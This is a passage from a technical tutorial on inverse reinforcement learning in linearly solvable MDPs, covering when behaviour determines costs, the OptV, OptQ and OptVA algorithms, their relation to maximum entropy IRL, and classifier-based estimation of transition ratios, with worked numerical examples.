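In a first-exit problem, the observer learns the actual cost of each ordinary state, because the agent can incur that cost again with every extra step it takes before exiting. If there are several goals, behaviour also shows how much more one costs than another. In an average-cost problem, the agent can never stop, so an observer cannot tell whether every state's cost has been raised by the same amount. This hardly matters to a neuroscientist who wants to know which states an animal prefers, but it would matter to someone who wanted to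 know whether the animal would leave if it could.

The ratios also don't determine the KL weight. Every term on the right-hand side of the last identity in the first table is multiplied by β, so the ratios determine βq and βv but not q, v and β separately. Uchibe's method therefore estimates the two products and does not treat β as a separate parameter. In the three-state example, an agent with a KL weight of 2 and a cost of 2 ln 2 at each ordinary state would behave exactly like the original agent. An observer can compare the costs of different states for the same agent. But if one rat departs from the passive dynamics more than another, it may dislike the high-cost states more or have a lower KL weight.

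The observer must also know the discount factor. If the agent in the example discounts later costs with γ = 0.9, the same four log ratios imply v(A) = 2.66 and v(B) = 1.44, with state costs of 0.96 at A and 0.84 at B. A is then more costly than B, whereas the undiscounted model gives them equal costs. Both models reproduce the behaviour perfectly, so the four ratios cannot distinguish between them.

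### When different costs produce the same behaviour

In the three-state example, the policy uniquely determines the cost and value functions, apart from the constants, but this is not true of every LMDP. Dvijotham and Todorov present the LMDP as a way to avoid degeneracy because, they say, its cost and value functions are "uniquely defined given the policy".

In a ring of four states numbered 1 to 4, the passive dynamics move to either neighbour with equal probability at each step and never stay put. The process never ends, and the agent minimises its average cost. For any state cost q, raising q by 2k at states 1 and 3 and lowering it by 2k at states 2 and 4 does not change the optimal transitions. Every step takes the agent from an odd state to an even one or back, so it spends half its time on each kind whatever it does, and the increases and decreases cancel. In the log ratio, v rises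 by k at odd states and falls by k at even ones, which offsets the change in q.

An agent for which every state costs 1 thus follows the passive dynamics, and so does an agent for which odd states cost 2 and even states cost nothing. An observer who assumed that only one cost function could produce this behavior might conclude that the second agent was indifferent between the states, when it would accept a control cost to avoid the odd ones if it could.

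Adding a goal does not necessarily solve the problem. If state 4 becomes a goal with a known cost of zero, raising the costs of states 1 and 3 by k and lowering the cost of state 2 by k still leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every route from state 1 makes one more visit to odd states than to even states before reaching the goal, so the change adds k to the cost of each route.

Suppose two sets of costs produce the same u*, and let d(x) be the difference between their costs-to-go at x. The log ratios for transitions out of x fix the differences in v between the next states, so d must have the same value at every state that can follow x. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states belong to one linked group, d is a constant and only the constants in the table above remain undetermined. If there are several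 groups, the observer can add a different constant to v in each group and adjust q to match, without changing u*.

In the three-state example, A can lead to A or B, and B can lead to A or G, so all three states are linked. On the ring, states 1 and 3 both lead to states 2 and 4, and vice versa. This makes two groups, odd and even, with no link between them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives similar cases, including two states that lead only to each other and a grid on which cells are linked only to cells of the same colour. If an animal on a chessboard moves one square north, south, east or west at every step, it always lands on a square of the other colour. Its behaviour can show its preferences among the white squares and among the black squares, but not whether it prefers white to black.

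Forced moves also limit what an observer can recover. If the agent in the three-state example had to go from A to B, the log ratio for that transition would always be zero. The observer could still recover the sum of q(A) and q(B), but not each value separately.

Dvijotham and Todorov tested their method on a grid that allowed diagonal moves. On an open grid these moves link adjacent squares, so this problem did not affect the test. Letting the agent stay put in any state also avoids the problem. Each state can then lead to itself and to its neighbours, which links it to them, so all states on a connected map belong to the same group.

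The ring is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes the cost using a function h, as described in the first section. An LMDP usually rules out shaping because the altered cost would depend on the agent's choice of transitions as well as the state. But when h has the same value at every possible next state from a given state, the altered cost there still depends only on the state.

### Other conditions for a unique cost

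*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the idea of linked states, and calls the condition that all states are linked "decomposability". In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a more precise version for discounted problems in which the agent earns a bonus for random behaviour. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the cost depends only on the state, behaviour determines the cost up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The result also applies to an LMDP, where choosing next-state probabilities plays the same role as choosing action probabilities.

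When actions have uncertain outcomes, links between states do not always make it possible to recover the costs. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent with a single action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the agent makes no choices, so its behaviour contains no information about costs. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where decomposability holds but recovery fails, and replaces decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact condition for any set of actions, which is that only a constant shaping function h may change the cost by an amount that depends on the state alone. In an LMDP the agent controls every transition probability separately, and this condition reduces to the one about links.

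*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a different condition for agents that face a deadline. It also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, but lets the cost depend on both the state and the action. When the agent can reach every state from every other state, an observer can recover the cost up to a constant, given a long enough horizon, if and only if the map is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than one divides the length of every loop. The ring fails this condition because all its loops have even length.

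Aperiodicity is a weaker requirement than having all states linked, as an example from Cao and colleagues shows. From a hall the agent can go to the kitchen or the cellar. The kitchen leads only to the hall, and the cellar leads only to the kitchen. The map has loops of two and three steps, so it is aperiodic. The kitchen and the cellar are linked through the hall, but the hall is not linked to either. In an endless average-cost problem, an observer can never separate the cost of the kitchen from the cost of the hall, because the kitchen always leads to the hall. With a deadline, the observer can separate them. If time runs out after the next room, an agent in the hall compares only the costs of the kitchen and the cellar, so the hall's cost doesn't affect its choice. Cao and colleagues show that a horizon of seven is enough to recover all the costs on this map.

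Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to give the mouse somewhere to stay still, since a single resting place makes the map aperiodic. This is good advice if the mouse knows the experiment has a deadline and the experimenter records how its choices change as the deadline approaches. Without a deadline, one resting place may not be enough. For example, on a one-way ring of four states with a resting place at state 1, only states 1 and 2 are linked. Letting the mouse rest everywhere would be safer.

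The deadline helps only because the cost stays the same over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider costs that may change at every step and depend on the action. Any choice of values before the deadline then fits the behaviour, so they add an assumption, for example that the cost changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each period for as long as a single cost can explain the behaviour, and starts a new period when none can. In an LMDP with changing state costs, the behaviour reveals more about the costs, because they still can't depend on the transition. If all states are linked at each step, only one constant per step remains undetermined.

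Several recent papers describe all the costs that fit, without requiring the cost to depend on the state alone. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that there is one compatible cost for each function of the state, and select one of them by least squares. They explain in the paper that this only chooses a representative, although their abstract describes it as resolving the ambiguity. Least squares applied to the ring would also return a single cost, but selecting that cost would not make it any more likely to be the agent's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the description to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also gives no information about costs in situations the agent never visits.

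### Observing the agent in a second environment

An observer who cannot recover the cost from one environment may be able to recover it from two. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the cost up to a constant if they come from the same cost but from sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, they first fitted a cost to a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted cost reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed substantially from the true cost. When they added a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true cost up to a constant and a small numerical error.

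On the ring, however, a second discount factor would not help. If the cost of odd states rises by some amount and the cost of even states falls by the same amount, the agent's discounted total from any given starting state changes by an amount that depends on γ but not on the path it takes. The cost change therefore doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, whatever the value of γ. The second environment has to break the alternation between odd and even states, for instance by letting the agent stay where it is.

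In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which environments to use. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to add the most information about the parts of the cost that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a cost that transferred equally well. They assume that the agent is optimal, that its degree of randomness is known and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, although they bound the error when the agent is not quite optimal.

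### A restriction that data can violate

Everything so far assumes that the behaviour came from an LMDP. The log ratio also provides a way to check this, because it must split into one term for the current state and one for the next:

R(x,x') = [v(x) − q(x)] + [−v(x')]

It follows that the agent's preference between two next states cannot depend on where it is coming from. If x and y can both lead to w and w', then

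R(x,w) − R(x,w') = R(y,w) − R(y,w')

because both sides equal v(w') − v(w). The other versions of the identity imply the same equality, with v multiplied by γ and β where they apply. With a finite horizon, it holds separately at each time step.

Suppose an agent on the ring moves clockwise nine times in ten. From state 1, it chooses state 2 over state 4, so v(4) − v(2) would have to be ln 9, or 2.2. From state 3, it chooses state 4 over state 2, so the same difference would have to be −2.2. No state cost can explain this behaviour. The agent may dislike turning back, in which case the cost depends on the transition and not only on the state. It may have momentum, which the observer's definition of the state omits. Or a current may carry it clockwise, in which case the observer has the wrong passive dynamics. An ordinary model with a separate cost for each action would fit the data, and the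 observer would see no sign of a problem.

The test is stricter on some maps than on others. The three-state example has two free transition probabilities, one at A and one at B, and two differences in value to explain them, so any behaviour that makes all four transitions passes the test. The ring has four free probabilities but only two differences in value, one within each linked group, so the behaviour must satisfy two independent restrictions. A 10-by-10 grid where the agent can stay put or move to any adjacent square, including diagonally, has 684 free probabilities and 99 differences in value, which leaves 585 restrictions.

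Cao and colleagues give the corresponding test for ordinary actions. A cost that depends only on the state can explain a policy if and only if a set of linear equations for the values has a solution. There is one equation for each state-action pair but only one unknown for each state, so most policies fail. When no exact solution exists, they suggest the least-squares solution, which comes closest to removing the cost's dependence on the action. They also work out a continuous case in which the agent shifts a position by a chosen amount, the cost is quadratic, and there is no penalty for departing from any particular passive motion. If the noise has constant size, a state cost can explain the behaviour only when the agent aims for the same average next position wherever it starts. Most controllers move only part of the way at each step, so an analyst would have to add an action cost to explain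 them.

Assuming that state costs cannot be negative, as Dvijotham and Todorov do, gives the observer a second check. In a first-exit problem, the log ratio for staying in state x is −q(x), so an agent should never be more likely to stay in a state than it would be under the passive dynamics. If a rat on its way to food lingers in one corner of a maze more than it would under the passive dynamics, the observer has to allow for the possibility that the corner is pleasant, which would make its state cost negative.

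In practice the ratios are estimated from data, and the estimates for rare transitions are especially noisy, so an observer should expect small violations even from a true LMDP. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the observer's model of the passive dynamics overstates the probability of certain next states by the same factor from every current state, the log ratio still splits into two terms, and the error ends up in the estimate of v.

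## OptV: maximum likelihood over value functions

Log ratios estimated from a limited number of observed transitions are noisy, and different pairs of transitions give conflicting estimates of the same difference in cost-to-go. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm OptV combines them by maximum likelihood. It finds the cost-to-go v that makes the observed transitions most probable, then computes the state cost q from v. Its inputs are a list of transitions (x, x') and the passive dynamics p, which it treats as exactly known.

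### The likelihood of a cost-to-go

Any guess at v implies a set of transition probabilities, because the optimal agent reweights p by z = exp(−v). The likelihood of the guess is the product of these probabilities over all the observed transitions. OptV takes the logarithm, reverses the sign and drops the terms in log p, which do not depend on v. It then minimises what is left:

L(v) = Σ a(x') v(x') + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

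Here a(x') is the number of observed arrivals at x', b(x) is the number of departures from x, and the innermost sum is G[z](x). Each observed transition adds to L the term v(x') + log G[z](x), which is minus the log transition ratio that v predicts. OptV therefore chooses the v that maximizes the total log ratio of the observed transitions.

Suppose that in the three-state example an observer has recorded 330 trips to the goal G, of which 270 started at A and 60 at B:

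| From | To A | To B | To G | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | – | 400 |
| B | 30 | – | 330 | 360 |
| Arrivals | 130 | 300 | 330 | 760 |

The observer knows that every passive probability is 1/2 and that v(G) is zero, so

L = 130 v(A) + 300 v(B) + 400 log [ ½ exp(−v(A)) + ½ exp(−v(B)) ] + 360 log [ ½ exp(−v(A)) + ½ ]

The slope of L with respect to the cost-to-go of any state is the number of observed arrivals there minus the number that v predicts from the observed departures. If v were zero everywhere, the agent would follow the passive dynamics and arrive at A 380 times. It arrived only 130 times, so v(A) has to be higher. At the true values, v(A) = ln 11 and v(B) = ln(11/3), the slopes are

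A: 130 − 400 × 1/4 − 360 × 1/12 = 0

B: 300 − 400 × 3/4 = 0

G: 330 − 360 × 11/12 = 0

The true v therefore minimises L. The linear Bellman equation then gives the state cost:

q(x) = v(x) + log G[z](x)

For A this is ln 11 + log(2/11) = ln 2, and for B it is ln(11/3) + log(6/11), which is also ln 2.

The counts in this example match the agent's probabilities exactly, but counts from a real sample would vary. The usual formulas for sampling error give the estimated cost a standard error of 0.09 for A and 0.21 for B, compared with a true cost of 0.69 for both. The estimate for B is less precise because it relies on the 30 moves from B back to A, the rarest in the data. Four times as many trips would halve both standard errors.

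Dvijotham and Todorov use the same algorithm for first-exit, average-cost and discounted problems, except for the last step, which computes the cost q from v. In a discounted problem, the search finds γv, so the observer divides by γ before computing q.

### Why the search is over v

Each desirability z corresponds to exactly one v, so OptV could search for either, but L is convex only in v. A convex function curves upwards, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. As a function of v, the first part of L is linear and the second is a sum of logarithms of sums of exponentials, which is convex. As a function of z, the second part is a sum of logarithms of weighted averages, which curves downwards.

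Todorov's biased coin shows the difference this makes. Suppose 27 of 100 tosses come up heads and the observer sets v to zero for tails. The best estimate of v for heads is log(73/27) = 0.99, which corresponds to z = 0.37. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at the current guess to predict where the minimum is, then moves there. If the observer searches over z and starts at z = 2, the curvature has the wrong sign, and the first step goes to 6.5, further from the answer. Searching over v from the same starting point gives v = 1.09 after one step, which is close to the best estimate.

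Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima. When each state has its own z, the change of variables cannot create new minima, but it can create long, nearly flat stretches where a search stalls.

OptV minimizes L by Newton's method on v, shortening any step that doesn't reduce L enough. In the three-state example, starting from zero, the estimates of v(A) are 1.67, 2.23, 2.39 and 2.40, and the last is correct to three decimal places. Each full Newton step requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. In an earlier version of the method, Todorov used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes much less computation, because he had found that the off-diagonal terms tend to be small.

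### What the counts leave out

L depends on the data only through the numbers of arrivals and departures at each state, not on which departure led to which arrival. This follows from the model, in which the agent's preference between two next states doesn't depend on its current state. Using these counts saves time when there are more transitions than states.

If the model is wrong, however, the pairings that OptV ignores may contain the evidence. Suppose an observer records 100 departures from each state by the agent that circles the four-state ring clockwise nine times in ten. Each state then has 100 arrivals, 90 from one neighbour and 10 from the other. An agent that wandered at random would also arrive about 100 times at each state, so OptV would give both agents the same v, which implies that neither had any preference among the states within its reach. To discover the mistake, the observer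 has to compare the fitted transition probabilities with the observed pairs. The fit predicts 50 clockwise moves from each state, but the data contain 90.

### States the agent never reaches

If the agent could have moved to some state but never did, L keeps falling as the cost-to-go of that state rises, and the estimate goes to infinity, as if the state were forbidden. The agent may not have moved there only because there were too few observations. An agent that takes one branch of a fork 5% of the time has a better than one in three chance of never taking it in 20 visits.

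L contains no information about a state that none of the observed departures could have led to. For example, if every trip starts in the same state and the agent can't return to it, the observer learns how the agent leaves that state but not its cost-to-go, and so can't compute its state cost from any number of trips. Todorov tested the inverse method on the car that has to park on a hill, and his map of the inferred cost-to-go has blank areas where no observed transition landed.

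The observer can fill such gaps by writing v as a weighted sum of features, which are known functions of the state such as its distance from a wall, and estimating the weights. L is still convex in the weights, so the same search works. A state that the agent never reached then gets its cost-to-go from states with similar features. A poor choice of features can hide real differences between states.

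### Searching over costs

Dvijotham and Todorov also derived OptQ, which maximises the same likelihood but searches over q. For complete trips to a goal, the path formula gives

L(q) = Σ over trips [ log z(x₀) + Σ q(xₜ) ]

where x₀ is the start of the trip and the inner sum covers every state on it. In the example this is 270 log z(A) + 60 log z(B) + 400 q(A) + 360 q(B), which equals −198.6 at the true costs. OptV's formula gives the same number at the true cost-to-go.

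The formula looks simpler than OptV's, but it contains z, which depends on the costs of all the states. OptQ therefore has to solve the forward problem, the linear Bellman equation, each time it tries new costs. OptV avoids this because L(v) requires only the passive probabilities of transitions out of the states where observed transitions start. The two algorithms give identical results when each state has its own parameter, but they generally differ with features, because a weighted sum of features for v does not correspond to a weighted sum for q. For analysts who want features for the cost, Dvijotham and Todorov recommend learning v first, computing q from it, and then fitting the cost features by linear regression.

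L is also convex in q, because the path-integral formula makes z(x₀) a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each path, and the logarithm of such a sum is convex. Dvijotham and Todorov's proof assumes that costs are not negative and that the agent can exit directly from every ordinary state. The three-state example violates the second assumption, because the agent cannot move directly from A to G, but the path argument works whenever the sum is finite. The argument does require complete trips, which OptV does not need. If the data are scattered transitions with more arrivals than departures at some state, log z for that state enters L with a minus sign, and L may not be convex in q.

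Dvijotham and Todorov called OptV the first inverse algorithm that does not solve the forward problem, but economists already had a method that avoided much of the same computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993. It estimates people's choice probabilities directly from the data and uses them to approximate the values of later choices. The method evaluates this estimated policy once, before the search for the costs begins, whereas the older nested fixed point algorithm solves the whole forward problem at every step of the search, as OptQ does.

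### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

By 2010 a well-known inverse method already had much in common with OptQ. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They looked for a probability distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of each kind of road, and many distributions do. Among these they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those in the data. On a map where each action has one certain outcome, the result is

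P(path) ∝ exp( −Σ c(xₜ) )

where c is a cost to be estimated. The method, often shortened to MaxEnt, derives this formula from a statistical principle. It was not clear what control problem, if any, the drivers were supposed to be solving.

Dvijotham and Todorov answered this by comparing the formula with the path probabilities of an LMDP, which are proportional to P(path) × exp(−Σ q(xₜ)). The two agree if the passive dynamics are uniform, meaning that every available move is equally likely, because P(path) then contributes nothing. MaxEnt therefore inverts an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics, which makes it a special case of OptQ. Its recursion for the normalising constant also closely resembles the repeated substitution that solves for z.

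The costs themselves agree only after a conversion. If k(x) moves are available at x, uniform passive dynamics give each one a probability of 1/k(x), and MaxEnt has no such factor. Its cost has to make up the difference:

c(x) = q(x) + log k(x)

The same conversion follows from Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 review, which treats an LMDP as an ordinary deterministic problem with a bonus for randomness. In the three-state example, A and B each have two available moves, so MaxEnt would estimate a cost of 2 ln 2 at each, twice the LMDP's state cost, although both models would predict the same behaviour.

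Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which the number of moves matters. Three routes of equal cost lead from one place to another. The first splits from the other two at the start, and those two split from each other later. MaxEnt gives each route a probability of one third. An LMDP with equal route costs and a random walk as its passive dynamics gives the first route one half and the others a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues criticise an earlier model for producing these same probabilities, since the routes are equally good. For an LMDP, the probabilities are right if an uncontrolled agent would choose at random at each fork.

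The conversion also explains a difficulty that Ziebart and colleagues mention. When paths can be of any length, MaxEnt's normalising constant can be infinite even if every state has a positive cost. In the example, the number of paths from A to G grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each extra step, so the sum is infinite if the MaxEnt cost is below about 0.48 per step. An LMDP cost of zero corresponds to a MaxEnt cost of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is high enough. The sum is always finite if q is not negative and the passive dynamics can reach a goal from every state.

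OptV and MaxEnt both adjust their estimates until predicted counts match observed ones. But MaxEnt predicts how often the agent visits each state over whole trajectories, which requires the full policy for the current costs. OptV takes each state the agent leaves in the data and predicts only the next state. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) also identifies computing the full policy as a bottleneck in MaxEnt, because the normalising constant depends on it.

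Uniform passive dynamics poorly describe a swinging leg or a falling pendulum, which moves in a particular way without any control, though they may suit a road map. Dvijotham and Todorov consider this a serious limitation of MaxEnt for physical systems. For problems where actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described in 2022 as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. People still use the original MaxEnt, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact algorithm for it that learned rewards better than the approximate ones and could handle a large driving dataset.

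### Applying OptV to ordinary decision problems

Many agents choose from a short list of actions and cannot set their transition probabilities freely. *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023) notes that the LMDP method is convex and avoids solving the forward problem, but that it assumes direct control over transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov answer this kind of objection by pointing out that an LMDP can approximate an ordinary MDP. They adapt Todorov's conversion, described earlier, to the case where the observer doesn't know the state cost.

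The observer has to know the transition probabilities p(x'|x,a) of each action and the cost r(a) of taking it. The unknown is ℓ(x), the part of the cost that depends only on the state. The LMDP should charge the same for each action as the ordinary problem does:

ℓ(x) + r(a) = q(x) + KL( p(·|x,a) || p(·|x) )

If k next states are possible from x and there are k actions, this gives k equations. There are k + 1 unknowns, the k passive probabilities and the difference ℓ(x) − q(x), so the last equation is that the probabilities sum to one. The observer solves for the passive dynamics, runs OptV on the data, and adds the difference to q to get ℓ.

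Suppose an agent can try to go left or right and succeeds nine times in ten. If both actions cost the same, the passive probabilities are 1/2 each, and ℓ is 0.37 higher than q. If going left costs 1 more than going right, the passive probability of left falls to 0.22, because the LMDP represents an action's extra cost as a lower passive probability of the move.

The resulting costs aren't guaranteed to be accurate, because OptV fits an LMDP model to the behaviour of an ordinary agent. The agent in this example can't make a left turn more than 90% likely, but an LMDP agent can by incurring a control cost. An ordinary agent also switches abruptly from one action to the other when their values cross, while an LMDP agent changes its probabilities gradually.

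### Tests on a grid and a pendulum

Dvijotham and Todorov first tested this approximation on grids with obstacles. The agent solved the ordinary grid problem from the first section, in which a move sometimes doesn't take it where it intended. Costs were discounted and depended only on the state. They compared OptV with three earlier methods, by Ng and Russell, by Abbeel and Ng, and by Syed and colleagues.

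OptV was the fastest method on every grid size, and the value function it inferred was very similar to the true one. The resulting policy had an expected cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. Because the passive dynamics were uniform, OptQ and MaxEnt gave the same answer as OptV, but they took about 20 times as long. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and colleagues recovered the policy exactly, though they are not designed to recover the cost. Ng and Russell's method selects a cost, but the value function computed from it was quite different from the true one.

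The discount factor was 0.5, so a cost five steps ahead counted for only about 3% of its full amount. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the approximation works for an agent that plans far ahead.

In the second test, the agent had to bring an inverted pendulum to the upright position at low speed. Dvijotham and Todorov divided position and speed into a 70-by-70 grid. This time the agent was solving an LMDP, so OptV needed no approximation. Its policy differed from the optimal one by less than one part in a billion and had an average cost of 13.06. The average cost was 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for Syed and colleagues' method, and both methods were orders of magnitude slower than OptV.

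These differences are partly due to the choice of test. The behaviour came from the class of problems that OptV assumes, and the other two methods were limited to a coarse list of control signals, with 10 values for Abbeel and Ng's method and 70 for that of Syed and colleagues. Dvijotham and Todorov kept the lists short to limit the running time.

Both tests also gave every method exact frequencies, as if from infinite data. With exact transition probabilities and the right model, an observer can calculate v directly from the log ratios. The pendulum result confirms that OptV's calculations are correct and fast, but not that it works with the few thousand transitions an experiment might provide.

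### OptVA for continuous states

A third test used a finite sample of 12,000 transitions. The pendulum now had to swing like a metronome, at a constant speed in either direction. The state cost was low at speeds near 2.5 in both directions and increased with distance from those speeds, and the process never ended. OptV with a separate value for each grid cell did poorly. On the 70-by-70 grid of the previous test, 12,000 transitions would average fewer than three per cell.

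For such problems, Dvijotham and Todorov developed OptVA, which represents v as a weighted sum of Gaussian bases instead of giving each cell its own value. Each basis is a smooth bump that covers a region of the state space. At every point, OptVA divides each bump's height by the total height of all the bumps, so v(x) is an average of the weights in which nearby bumps count most. A single observed transition therefore affects the estimate over a whole region.

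The algorithm has to choose both the weights and the positions and shapes of the bumps. It works in two nested loops:

1. With the bumps fixed, L is convex in the weights, and the inner loop finds the best weights quickly.
2. The outer loop then moves and reshapes the bumps a little in the direction that most reduces L, and the inner loop runs again.

The outer problem isn't convex, so the result can depend on where the bumps start. OptVA places them at the centres of clusters in the data and sets their widths from the distances between neighbouring centres. A good controller spends most of its time in good parts of the state space, which is where v needs the most detail. Dvijotham and Todorov argue that this makes adapting the bases much easier in the inverse problem than in the forward problem, which has no expert data to show which regions matter.

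Ten bases were enough for the metronome. The inferred value function vaguely resembled the true one when the bases were in their starting positions, and was quite accurate after they adapted. This is better evidence for practical use than the earlier tests, although the data still came from a simulated LMDP with known passive dynamics, and the state had only two dimensions. OptVA computes G[z] by summing values on a small grid around the expected next state, which becomes infeasible in many dimensions. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest using standard approximations for Gaussian integrals instead, but did not test them.

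### Value features and cost features

OptV and OptVA need features that describe the cost-to-go, whereas most inverse methods use features of the cost. Cost features are usually easier to design. An engineer can guess that a walking robot should stay upright and save energy, but the total future cost of a given posture is much harder to guess. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that the other methods need both kinds of features in large problems, because they must approximate values or policies to solve the forward problem.

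Sanghvi and colleagues point out another drawback of value features, which is that they may not transfer to a new environment. If the passive dynamics of the three-state example changed so that B led to the goal only one time in ten, v(A) would rise from 2.40 to 3.93, even though the state costs had not changed. To predict behaviour in the new environment, an observer would have to compute q from the old v and then solve the forward problem once with the new passive dynamics. If the new environment also contained new states, the observer would need a way to assign costs to them, such as the regression on cost features that Dvijotham and Todorov recommend.

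*Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (Ha and Choi, 2016) derives value features from the passive dynamics. A robot that drifts at random for a few steps probably stays in the same room, and its exact starting point soon makes little difference to where it ends up. The method groups states whose random futures are nearly the same. Longer drifts give larger groups, and so fewer and coarser features. The method first fits v with coarse features, then adds finer ones in the regions the agent visits most. The coarse solution can also serve as the starting point for a finer one.

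Ha and Choi tested the method on a map of 25 rooms, arranged in five groups of five and represented by 2,500 states. Features based on about eight steps of drift roughly corresponded to single rooms, and 421 of them recovered the value and cost functions almost exactly. At about 256 steps, only 25 features remained, and they gave a rougher estimate that still showed which groups of rooms the agent preferred. Ha and Choi designed the method partly because real data are too sparse to determine v everywhere, but they too tested it with exact frequencies, so its advantage with sparse data is plausible but unproven.

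Other researchers have developed convex methods without assuming an LMDP. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker observe that most current inverse methods are not convex, which makes their results harder to reproduce. They rewrite Ng and Russell's original formulation for standard convex optimisation software and extend it to recorded trajectories that are inconsistent with optimal behaviour. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a convex method for systems with linear dynamics that, like OptV, does not repeatedly solve for a policy or value function.

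## Estimating the ratio from samples with a classifier

OptV requires the observer to know the passive dynamics exactly and to sum over every possible next state. Neither is practical in a video game, where a state is a screen image. Instead of the exact passive dynamics, LogReg-IRL (inverse reinforcement learning by logistic regression) needs only baseline data, meaning sample transitions from an agent that exerts no control. It trains a classifier to tell the observed agent's transitions from the baseline ones, then computes the log transition ratio from the classifier's output.

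### How a classifier measures a ratio

Suppose the observer pools Nᵤ items from the agent with N_b baseline items and labels each one with its source. Item s makes up a fraction Pᵤ(s) of the agent's items and P_b(s) of the baseline items. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an item s drawn from the pool came from the agent is

D(s) = Nᵤ Pᵤ(s) / [ Nᵤ Pᵤ(s) + N_b P_b(s) ]

Dividing by 1 − D(s) and taking logarithms gives

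log [ D(s) / (1 − D(s)) ] = log [ Pᵤ(s) / P_b(s) ] + log ( Nᵤ / N_b )

The left-hand side is the log odds that the item came from the agent. The last term corrects for sample sizes and is zero when the two datasets are equally large.

Logistic regression fits D to the labels by minimizing the sum of −log D over the agent's items and −log(1 − D) over the baseline items. If an item occurs n times in the agent's data and m times in the baseline data, the sum is smallest when D = n/(n + m) for that item, which makes the log odds log(n/m). In continuous problems hardly any item occurs twice, so the classifier has to be a smooth function that pools data from nearby items.

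*Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that this equivalence holds for a large family of penalties for estimating ratios, which correspond one-to-one with penalties for classification. Analysts can therefore estimate ratios with ordinary classification software.

Estimating the log transition ratio takes two classifiers, both trained to distinguish controlled from passive samples. The frequency of a pair (x, x') is the frequency of x multiplied by the probability of moving from x to x', so the log odds from a classifier trained on pairs estimate the log transition ratio plus the log ratio of state frequencies. A second classifier, trained on states alone, estimates the log ratio of state frequencies. Subtracting its log odds from those of the first leaves the log transition ratio.

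In the three-state example, the observer had recorded 760 transitions by the agent. Suppose the observer also records 50 trips from A to G by an agent that follows the passive dynamics. These take six steps on average, which gives 300 baseline transitions:

| Transition | Agent | Baseline | Log odds of the pair | Log odds of the first state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
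| A to B | 300 | 100 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| B to A | 30 | 50 | −0.511 | 1.281 | −1.792 |
| B to G | 330 | 50 | 1.887 | 1.281 | 0.606 |

The last column contains the same log transition ratios as before, although the observer never knew that the passive probabilities were 1/2. The correction for sample sizes, log(760/300), appears in both log odds and cancels.

The estimates are less precise when the passive probabilities are unknown, because the baseline counts have sampling error too. The standard error of the estimated cost rises from 0.09 to 0.11 for A and from 0.21 to 0.27 for B.

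### Building the costs into the classifier

The method began with Uchibe and Doya (2014), in *Inverse reinforcement learning using Dynamic Policy Programming*, who estimated the ratio between the agent's action probabilities and those of a baseline policy. Uchibe later applied it to state transitions and used deep neural networks. That version has two steps:

1. A first classifier separates the agent's states from the baseline states. Its log odds are s(x).
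2. A second classifier separates the agent's pairs from the baseline pairs. Its log odds must have the form s(x) + v(x) − q(x) − γv(x').

One network computes q from the current state, and another computes v from the current state and again from the next state. The first classifier stays fixed while the second trains. Training adjusts both networks until their sum separates the pairs as well as it can. The networks then estimate the state cost q and the cost-to-go v.

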